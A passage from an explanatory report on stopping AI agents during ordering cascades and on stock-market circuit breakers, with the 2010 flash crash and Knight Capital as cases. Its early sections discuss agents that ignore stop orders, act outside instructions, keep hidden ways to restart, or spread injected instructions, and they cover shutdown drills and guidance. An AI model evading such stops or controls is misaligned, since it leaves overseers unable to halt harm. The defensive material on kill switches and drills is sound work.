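An incomplete stop works here because the harm comes from many small orders combined. It would not be enough if a single agent could do serious damage alone, for example by deleting a database or paying a stranger.

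### Actions that a stop doesn't undo

Some actions are already under way when a stop takes effect. The model may have output an order that the host hasn't sent yet, or the host may have sent an order that the wholesaler hasn't entered. The number of orders in transit is roughly the number placed per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to be entered. After a minute and 35 seconds without a cap, the shops place about 47 orders a second. If each takes five seconds to get from the model to the wholesaler's database, about 235 more orders arrive after the models have stopped, unless the hosts or the wholesaler discard them.

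Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. If a shop's agent is stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the next agent may pay it again. In ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point warns that a stop can leave a software migration or a customer's request unfinished, and that users may start to bypass controls that interrupt their work too often. Check Point recommends an immediate automatic stop when an attacker has taken over an agent. For the more common case of an agent that uses forbidden means to do its task, it prefers to block only the forbidden action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In Check Point's own research tests, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any protection. This method can't stop the restocking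 cascade, because no single order in it is forbidden.

A task marked as cancelled may already have had effects. MCP's cancellation rules cover stopping the work and freeing resources, but not reversing completed steps, and CancelTask only changes the task's state. Reversing a completed step requires a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a payment or a return for a delivery.

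Compensating actions usually have to run in reverse order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the wholesaler has entered an order, charged the shop and loaded the truck, it first unloads the truck, then refunds the money and finally deletes the order. Each step can fail, so the software must be able to repeat it without, for example, refunding the shop twice. The software also needs a record, made before the stop, of what the agent did. Some actions, such as emailing customers' records to someone, cannot be undone, and an apology only limits the damage.

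Compensation can set off another cascade. If each order adds one cent to the price, as before, 1,133 orders raise the price of a case from 40 dollars to 51.33. If the wholesaler deletes all these orders at once, the price drops back to 40 dollars, and agents that look for bargains may all buy again. The agents should therefore stay halted until the wholesaler has finished deleting the orders.

It is often easier to delay the step that is hard to reverse. In the restocking example, if the employee tells the models to stop at two minutes, they stop at 155 seconds. If the wholesaler holds every order for three minutes before shipping it, it can still delete all 13,100 orders. The hold could also slow the cascade itself. If only released orders affect the price, each generation takes 190 seconds instead of ten, and after nine and a half minutes the shops have placed 81 orders. A three-minute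 wait matters little for coffee that arrives on Thursday, but it would be too long for agents that trade shares or route electricity.

### Official guidance

In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

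They recommend that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, write down how to respond to defined scenarios, and automate the enforcement of those responses. Organisations should also restrict communication between agents to intended channels and run drills. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations' shutdown policies should cover failures of the monitoring system as well as misbehaviour by an agent. This resembles the fail-closed rule in Control Room, since an organisation that has lost its monitors can't tell whether its agents are behaving.

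National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that an organisation respond to an incident by automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking the credentials that the agents accessed, and removing any hidden way for them to restart. Before letting the agents run again, the organisation should test that the shutdown mechanism works and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

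Two gaps limit this guidance's usefulness against cascades. It defines a control incident by "uninstructed" actions, and counts an action caused by a hidden malicious instruction as instructed. An instruction that copies itself from agent to agent would therefore not be a control incident in itself, although it may be a cybersecurity incident. The restocking cascade probably wouldn't qualify as a control incident either, because every agent places orders that its owner has authorised.

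The other gap is in what organisations are told to monitor. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga notes that the guidance lists the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not identities and access tokens. A company that receives requests from someone else's agent can't see the agent's model or machine, but it can see and block the identity behind each request. Blocking that identity is the wholesaler's most practical way to stop an agent it doesn't own.

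### Stand-down drills

A stop mechanism that nobody has tested may fail, as OpenAI's did in September. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. Organisations would have to run the drill on agents working as a team, and agents would get no access to real systems until they passed.

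Tsipursky describes a more detailed version for broadband companies. An employee has a test agent make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent message to a supplier. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's own dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. The check on delegated tasks matters most for MCP and A2A because neither requires an agent to forward a cancellation.

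One reason to test whole groups is that a failure that is rare in a single agent can be likely somewhere in a large group. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring a stop, a test of one agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. In a group of a hundred, the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, if the failures are independent. Agents that share software are more likely to fail together, so a group may stop perfectly in one drill and ignore the order in the next. Repeated drills under different conditions would therefore reveal more than a single large one.

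For the restocking example, a useful drill would include test agents for the shops, the wholesaler and the importer. The testers would let the agents place simulated orders, tell them to stop, and measure the time until the last order arrives. They would also check for tasks still running at the importer. The drill would be hard to organise because it needs the consent of a hundred shopkeepers and at least two suppliers. IT Brew raises the related question of who may stop the agents when one company sells the software and another depends on it. A single company can settle this in advance for its own agents, but independent shops would need a contract or a marketplace rule that gives someone the authority.

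## The 2010 flash crash and the trading rules that followed

Stock exchanges decide in advance who may halt trading and when, and every trader must accept those rules to trade. The current US rules largely date from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than 4 per cent in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within a quarter of an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US shares.

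The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was worth a little over 50,000 dollars at the time, and all E-mini trading took place on a single platform run by CME Group in Chicago. Investors were already worried that day about Greece's finances and an uncertain election in Britain, and by 2 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was down about 1.5 per cent, according to the SEC chairman's testimony to Congress two weeks later.

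### A sale tied to volume

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect its share portfolio against further losses. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

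Volume is a poor guide to how much buyers can absorb, because a contract adds to it every time it changes hands. Suppose other trading comes to U contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. Total volume then settles at

U / (1 − 0.09 × m).

The reproduction number of this loop is 0.09 × m. Volume settles at 1.8 times U if m is 5, and at ten times U if m is 10. If m is 12 or more, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell. The program's selling grows in proportion to volume, even if nobody new wants to buy.

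Many of the first buyers were fast traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds and seldom holds much. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied more than 15,000 accounts using the exchange's records of every E-mini trade. They classed sixteen of these accounts as high-frequency traders, which together made up about a third of trading volume in the three days before the crash. Yet these sixteen never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with some 190 slower market makers, they held no more than 6,000, less than a twelfth of the fund's planned sale.

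Once the fast traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began to sell too. Shortly before the lowest point, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, according to the CFTC and SEC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. By then the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

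The next table shows how far prices had fallen since the previous day's close, according to early figures from the SEC (2010). The S&P 500 fund is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds the shares in the index and itself trades like a share.

| Time | E-mini | S&P 500 index | S&P 500 fund | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2:40 p.m. | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
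| 2:45 to 2:47 p.m. | 9.2% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| 3:00 p.m. | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 4:00 p.m. | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, can trigger one another in a chain. Before carrying out such a chain, the exchange's software checks whether it would move the price too far, and pauses trading if so. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or about 0.6 per cent.

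During the pause, traders could enter, change and withdraw orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The fund sold its remaining 40,000 contracts during the recovery, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

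The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which the two regulators set up five days after the crash, reviewed the safeguards. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, its members thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. The sequence of events supports the view that the pause worked, though other buyers might have arrived at that moment anyway.

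### From futures to individual shares

The selling reached the stock market through arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it costs more. As the E-mini fell, arbitrage traders bought it and sold the S&P 500 fund or shares of the companies in the index. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term investors sold about 30,000 more E-minis than they bought in the minutes before the low. A group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of that excess.

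As prices fell, many firms' trading systems then paused automatically while employees checked whether the data were correct. With few buyers left, some sell orders were matched with stub quotes, which were bids of about a cent that market makers entered only because they were required to quote a price. Many of the sellers were small investors whose stop orders sold their shares at whatever price was available. According to IFM (2011), shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded for one cent at 2:47:54. They had cost about 40 dollars earlier that afternoon.

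ETFs were affected most. The SEC chairman told Congress on 11 May that more than a quarter of them had temporarily lost over half of their 2 p.m. price. Individual shares and funds reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover, so the pause in Chicago did not protect them.

Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades. If a share cost 40 dollars at 2:40, a sale at 15 dollars was cancelled, but a sale at 17 dollars stood. Because the exchanges chose this threshold after the crash, a trader who bought at 15 dollars during it could not know whether the purchase would count.

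### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010) objected that the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the sale was under way. Waddell & Reed, the investment company that the press had identified as the seller, said in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that it was one of about 250 firms trading during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbed such sales easily.

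Those percentages understate the sale's effect because total volume includes contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. The sale was enormous relative to what buyers were willing to keep, which is the more relevant comparison. It was also the largest one-day change in any E-mini trader's position that year. But the sale can't fully explain the crash. The program sold more contracts in the minutes after the pause than in the thirteen minutes before it, yet the price rose once buyers returned.

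The role of the fast traders is also in dispute. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version emphasises that their behaviour did not change when prices fell. They had always bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, over periods of a few seconds, and this did little harm on an ordinary day.

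In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing the E-mini for years, including on 6 May 2010, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Spoofing means entering orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Large false sell orders can push the price down by making it look as if many people want to sell. The CFTC argued that Sarao's orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. However, he had switched off his program about five minutes before the lowest point, and he had used it on many days without a crash. The trade records of Kirilenko and colleagues can't show whether his spoofing contributed to the crash, because they don't include orders that were cancelled before they were filled.

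### Why the market-wide halts did not trigger

US exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since the crash of October 1987. In 2010, the thresholds for a halt were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow, which the exchanges converted into points every three months. On 6 May, the first threshold was 1,050 points. At its lowest, the Dow was down by just under 1,000 points, too little to trigger a halt.

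A larger fall might not have stopped trading either, because the rule also depended on the time of day. Before 2 p.m., a 10 per cent fall halted the market for an hour. Between 2 and 2:30 p.m. it halted the market for half an hour, and after that it had no effect. The crash came at about 2:45, when only a 20 per cent fall would have triggered a halt. The exchanges had wanted to avoid halts late in the day, which might leave investors unable to trade before the close.

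At the time of the crash, no rule halted trading in an individual stock across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a stock on its own platform, and did so on 6 May, but other exchanges could keep trading it.

### Price bands

Regulators began by introducing trading pauses for single shares in June 2010. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, all exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. But the pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could harm an investor and halt trading in the share.

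Price bands, known as limit up-limit down, prevent the extreme trade itself. The SEC approved them as a trial on 31 May 2012, according to Nasdaq's *LULD FAQ*, and exchanges introduced them in stages from April 2013. The calculation falls to the securities information processors, services that combine the prices from all exchanges. For each share, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the opening price as the first reference price. After that, calculate the average price of all trades in the preceding five minutes.
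2. Replace the reference price with the new average only if the two differ by at least 1 per cent and the old reference has applied for at least 30 seconds.
3. Set the lower band at reference × (1 − p) and the upper band at reference × (1 + p), where p is a fixed percentage. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands.
4. Start a limit state if the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell equals the lower band, or the highest price anyone bids equals the upper band.
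5. End the limit state if traders execute or cancel all the orders at the band within 15 seconds.
6. Otherwise, pause trading in the share on all exchanges for five minutes. The exchange that lists the share can extend the pause by five minutes and then reopens trading with an auction.

The first step follows an NYSE fact sheet, under which the midpoint of the opening quote can also be the first reference. The conditions in the second step come from CertFuel, a broker exam preparation site. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the percentages. Tier 1 contains some ETFs and the companies in the main large-company indices, and Tier 2 contains most other shares.

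| Previous closing price | p for Tier 1 | p for Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of 25 dollars, the bands are 23.75 and 26.25 dollars, as in an example on the LULD Plan website. Suppose an investor wants to sell 50,000 shares at any price. Buyers take 30,000 of them as the price falls to 23.75 dollars, and the other 20,000 remain for sale at that price. This starts a limit state at, say, 11:00:00. If buyers take all 20,000 by 11:00:15, trading continues without a pause. If any are left, trading pauses until 11:05:15. If the auction then produces a price of 22.80 dollars, that becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to 21.66 and 23.94 dollars.

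The 15 seconds give buyers time to return if they are only briefly absent, as on 6 May. If the share really has become less valuable instead, nobody will buy at the lower band, and the pause and auction let the price move to a new level. The Federal Register notice (2014) gives this as the reason for combining bands with pauses, since bands alone would block justified falls as well as mistaken ones.

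The bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far, because the reference price follows the market. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute and trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind the price. The rule about replacing the reference can lengthen the lag by up to a minute. The share is then never more than about 3.5 per cent below its reference, so it can lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching the 5 per cent band.

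### Market-wide halts since 2013

The SEC approved new market-wide halts on the same day as the price bands. The thresholds for these halts are based on the S&P 500's previous close, so they don't move during the day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

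If the index closed at 5,000 points the day before, the thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000 points. Each of the first two halts can occur only once a day, so if the index falls 7 per cent, recovers and falls 7 per cent again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

These thresholds would have halted trading on 6 May 2010, because the S&P 500 was down 8.6 per cent well before 3:25 p.m. But a 7 per cent threshold is easier to reach on a day when bad news justifies a large fall, and traders who see the market nearing it may hurry to sell before the halt.

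### Knight Capital's faulty server

Price bands and market-wide halts respond to the combined effect of all traders' orders. A failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 exposed a different weakness, in the controls that a single firm applies to its own orders. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

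Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, its technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so the setting still switched on the old code on the eighth server.

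The old code originally stopped sending small orders when a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest the old code. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending small orders after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass that on to the router.

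Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old code, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. While looking for the cause, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then also ran the old code, which made the problem worse.

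### Why price halts did little

Knight bought some shares and sold others in almost equal amounts, so its orders had little effect on the market as a whole. They did not always move individual prices much either. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made more than a fifth of the trades by volume and contributed to a price change of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

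The price bands had not started yet, and the existing single-share pauses required a move of 10 per cent within five minutes, or 30 per cent for most smaller companies. A share could therefore move 10 per cent over 45 minutes without triggering a pause. The pauses also didn't apply in the first 15 minutes of trading. Even if one share had been paused, Knight's servers could still have sent orders for the other 153.

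Price halts are poorly suited to such a fault because a mistaken order can have a normal price. Knight's own limit had the same weakness. It blocked orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the best available price, but the problem was the number of orders. The limit also didn't cover orders that customers had sent before the market opened, and all 212 customer orders were sent before then.

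### Checks before an order reaches the market

SEC Rule 15c3-5, also called the market access rule, addresses the firm that sends the orders. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it was already in force when Knight's router failed. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block:

- orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, set in advance for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
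- orders with a price or size outside set limits, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Unlike a halt, such a check can stop an order before it affects any price, and everyone else can continue to trade. The broker's software compares each order with the limits before sending it. Knight had a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The positions grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second on average, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the router within about a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate business, because the account held shares from other sources.

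Comparing the orders that left Knight's router with those that entered it would have caught the fault more directly, and the SEC criticised the firm for not doing so. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the router should not order more than 1,000. This check doesn't require anyone to judge what price is sensible or what limit suits the whole firm.

Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was small compared with its trading loss, which left the firm so short of capital that outside investors had to rescue it within days.

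Pre-trade checks would probably not have stopped the sale of 6 May 2010. CME Group already had automatic credit controls, limits on order size and price checks that day, and said they all worked as designed. The fund intended to sell 75,000 contracts and had the means to do so. Its program split the sale into small orders, and the average E-mini trade that day was for about five contracts.

### Kill functions

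If a faulty order passes the broker's checks, the exchange can still cut off the firm that sent it. After Knight's failure, exchanges added kill functions, which cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and refuse new ones, even if the firm has lost control of its own software. Who can use the function varies by exchange: it may be the firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange itself. Some exchanges trigger it automatically when the firm exceeds a set exposure.

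A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, a cut-off after five minutes would have left the firm with about 740 million dollars of unwanted positions instead of 6.65 billion. An exchange can block only the orders it receives. Knight's router sent orders to several trading venues, so each would have had to cut it off.

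## What trading halts did when they were triggered

Price bands and market-wide halts were tested most severely between 2015 and 2020. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. In January 2016, China's market-wide halt closed the market twice within four days of its introduction. In March 2020, the US market-wide halt stopped share trading four times in ten days. Regulators changed or suspended their rules after the first two episodes, and the US made its market-wide rules permanent after the third.

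### The pauses of August 2015

Investors worried about China's economy sold heavily before US exchanges opened on 24 August 2015. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most actively traded S&P 500 fund was already more than 5 per cent below its previous close, and E-mini futures had fallen to their 5 per cent limit.

The worst problems were in exchange-traded funds. Market makers estimate a fund's value by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and arbitrage normally keeps the fund's price close to that value. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, market makers had little basis for valuing the funds, and fund prices fell quickly to their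 lower bands.

Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds. Each pause kept out buyers who could have corrected the fund's price. One fund of less volatile S&P 500 shares paused 35 seconds after the market opened. It reopened four times before 10 a.m. and paused again within 32 seconds each time. Investors could trade it for less than two minutes of the first half hour. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said the five-minute pauses were sometimes too short for the underlying shares to settle.

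The way exchanges set the first reference price made the problem worse. If a security did not trade in the opening auction, they used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Suppose a fund is worth 40 dollars, but the only orders at the opening are a bid at 20 dollars and an offer at 42. The midpoint is 31 dollars, so a 5 per cent band allows trades only between 29.45 and 32.55 dollars, and nobody can trade at 40. According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis found that such midpoints were often skewed and that most pauses occurred in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

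Delayed openings can't explain all the extreme price swings. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index had them too, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pause. The ICI, which represents fund companies, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges had made the problems worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

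### China's four-day experiment

After Chinese shares fell 45 per cent between June and August 2015, regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index was down 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market closed at 1:33 p.m., after about six more minutes of trading. On 7 January, the index reached the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016*,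 a Bank of Finland publication, the regulator said the halt had amplified volatility.

Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent everyone from selling until the next day, so investors who needed cash had good reason to sell at once.

The US had seen a similar sequence on 27 October 1997, the first time its market-wide halt was triggered. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, recounts that trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the second threshold of 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and that having them so close together may have added to the selling. In 1998, the exchanges raised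 them to the levels that still applied during the flash crash.

Bad news may explain part of China's fall. Shares also fell in Hong Kong, where the new rule didn't apply. By 7 January they were down 7 per cent for the year, according to BOFIT, while Shanghai was down 12 per cent and Shenzhen 15 per cent. But selling in mainland China may have pushed down prices in Hong Kong, so the difference doesn't measure the halt's effect.

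### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the trading that triggers it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) explains it with traders who have to trade for reasons such as raising cash and have no special information about a share's value. A large sale lowers the price, so they prefer to spread it over time. When a halt seems close, they sell more now, at a worse price, because they may not be able to sell later.

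A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A trader has to sell 1,000 shares in two steps. Selling x shares in one step costs x² / 1,000 dollars, because each sale lowers the price for the next. With probability q, a halt begins before the second step, and each unsold share then costs the trader 2 dollars. If the trader sells x shares now, the expected cost is

x² / 1,000 + (1 − q) × (1,000 − x)² / 1,000 + 2q × (1,000 − x),

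which is lowest when

x = 1,000 / (2 − q).

With no risk of a halt, the trader sells 500 shares now. The best choice rises to 667 shares if q is 0.5 and to 909 if q is 0.9. These extra sales lower the price, which makes a halt more likely and gives other traders a reason to sell early too. The result depends on the cost of being unable to sell. If waiting through a halt cost nothing, the trader would sell fewer than 500 shares now.

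Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers a main market and a smaller one linked to it. Traders then move to the smaller market, so price swings and liquidity increase there and decrease on the main market. Smaller price swings on the main market may therefore mean only that trading has moved.

#### A magnet effect without hurried sellers

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. The model's market has no hidden information, and no single investor is large enough to move the price. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the more optimistic group borrows to buy extra shares.

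As long as the market is open, the optimists can reduce their debt by selling shares when the price falls. If a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, they can't, and a further fall could ruin them, so they have to be free of debt when the market closes. The pessimists will buy more shares only if the price falls to what they think the shares are worth. The optimists expect this, so they start to reduce their debt before the price reaches the threshold for a halt, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile.

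Suppose the optimists value a share at 100 dollars and the pessimists at 90. Without a halt, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the pessimists hold a tenth of the wealth, a halt lowers the price from about 99 dollars to 90 at the moment of closure. If they hold half, the price falls only from 95 to 90. In the model, a halt therefore increases volatility more when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

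A halt also has a benefit in the model, where it makes very large price ranges within one day less likely, although it makes moderate ones more likely. But the model's market has no flaws before the halt is added, so the model can't include most of the reasons for having one. The modelled halt also lasts for the rest of the day, which fits China's 7 per cent threshold better than a 15-minute pause, after which the optimists could trade again.

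### The case for a pause

Halts are meant partly to give investors time to find out why prices are falling. When exchanges introduced the US market-wide halt in 1988, its stated purpose was to give people a better opportunity to assess information, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). A false report is easier to correct during a pause than while programs are trading on it.

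A halt also helps investors who have borrowed against their shares. When the shares lose value, the broker demands more cash (a margin call) and sells the shares if the cash doesn't arrive in time. These forced sales lower prices and cause more margin calls. If investors can transfer cash during the halt, the broker doesn't have to sell.

Buyers may also return during a pause. When prices fall fast, buyers can't be sure what price they will pay, so many wait. A reopening auction reduces this uncertainty. While orders come in, the exchange publishes information about the balance of buyers and sellers. It then sets the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose sellers offer 600 shares for at least 21 dollars and another 400 for at least 23. Buyers want 300 shares at up to 24 dollars, another 500 at up to 23 and another 700 at up to 22. At 22 dollars, 600 shares can change hands,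 at 23 dollars 800, and at 24 dollars only 300. The exchange sets the price at 23 dollars, and no buyer pays more.

Most of these benefits depend on the market working badly. If prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, a halt only delays the fall. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, most theoretical studies find that halts make prices less informative than uninterrupted trading would. But trading might not continue smoothly without a halt. The presidential task force on the October 1987 crash, quoted by the MWCB Working Group, argued that disorder had stopped parts of the market anyway, and that planned halts were better than unplanned breakdowns.

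### Four halts in March 2020

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 reached its 7 per cent threshold on four days. The times and falls in the table come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Start of the 15-minute halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
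| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but didn't reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of the four days. The halts worked technically. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and all the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending.

Links to other markets were less reliable. CME, where the E-mini trades, didn't receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they reported after the halts had begun.

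#### Prices and liquidity after reopening

The Working Group found that second-to-second changes in quoted prices were unusually large on the four days but soon shrank after trading resumed. For most shares, they returned to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group's detailed results support a return to January's calmer level only for funds, although its conclusion does not limit the claim to them. In the first half hour after reopening, exchanges generally paused more securities for rising too fast than for falling too fast, which fits a rebound.

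*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the research department of the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body for exchanges, is also favourable. On average, returns became more stable after the halts, trading costs fell, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts increased both volatility and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices immediately after trading reopened. It compared changes around the halts with changes in a comparison group (difference-in-differences). But the halts also increased trading volume and brought buyers to the shares that had fallen most, so the study concludes that they helped to stabilise the market.

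The results may differ because the studies used different comparisons. Trading just before a halt is so turbulent that trading in the minutes afterward can be calmer than it was before the halt but still more volatile than it would have been without one.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Jian and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence for a magnet effect. They looked minute by minute for sudden price jumps in Chinese index futures during the ten trading days before the halt rule took effect and the four days under it. They left out the trading after each 5 per cent halt.

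| CSI 300 futures | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes studied | 2,700 | 624 |
| Minutes with a jump | 13 (0.48%) | 10 (1.60%) |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Contracts traded per minute | 52 | 81 |
| Contracts waiting at the best prices | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, even after Jian and colleagues controlled for liquidity, volatility and the latest price change. Traders' demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of waiting orders did not. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not increase near the threshold, so the effect appeared only in the jumps, only ten of which occurred under the rule.

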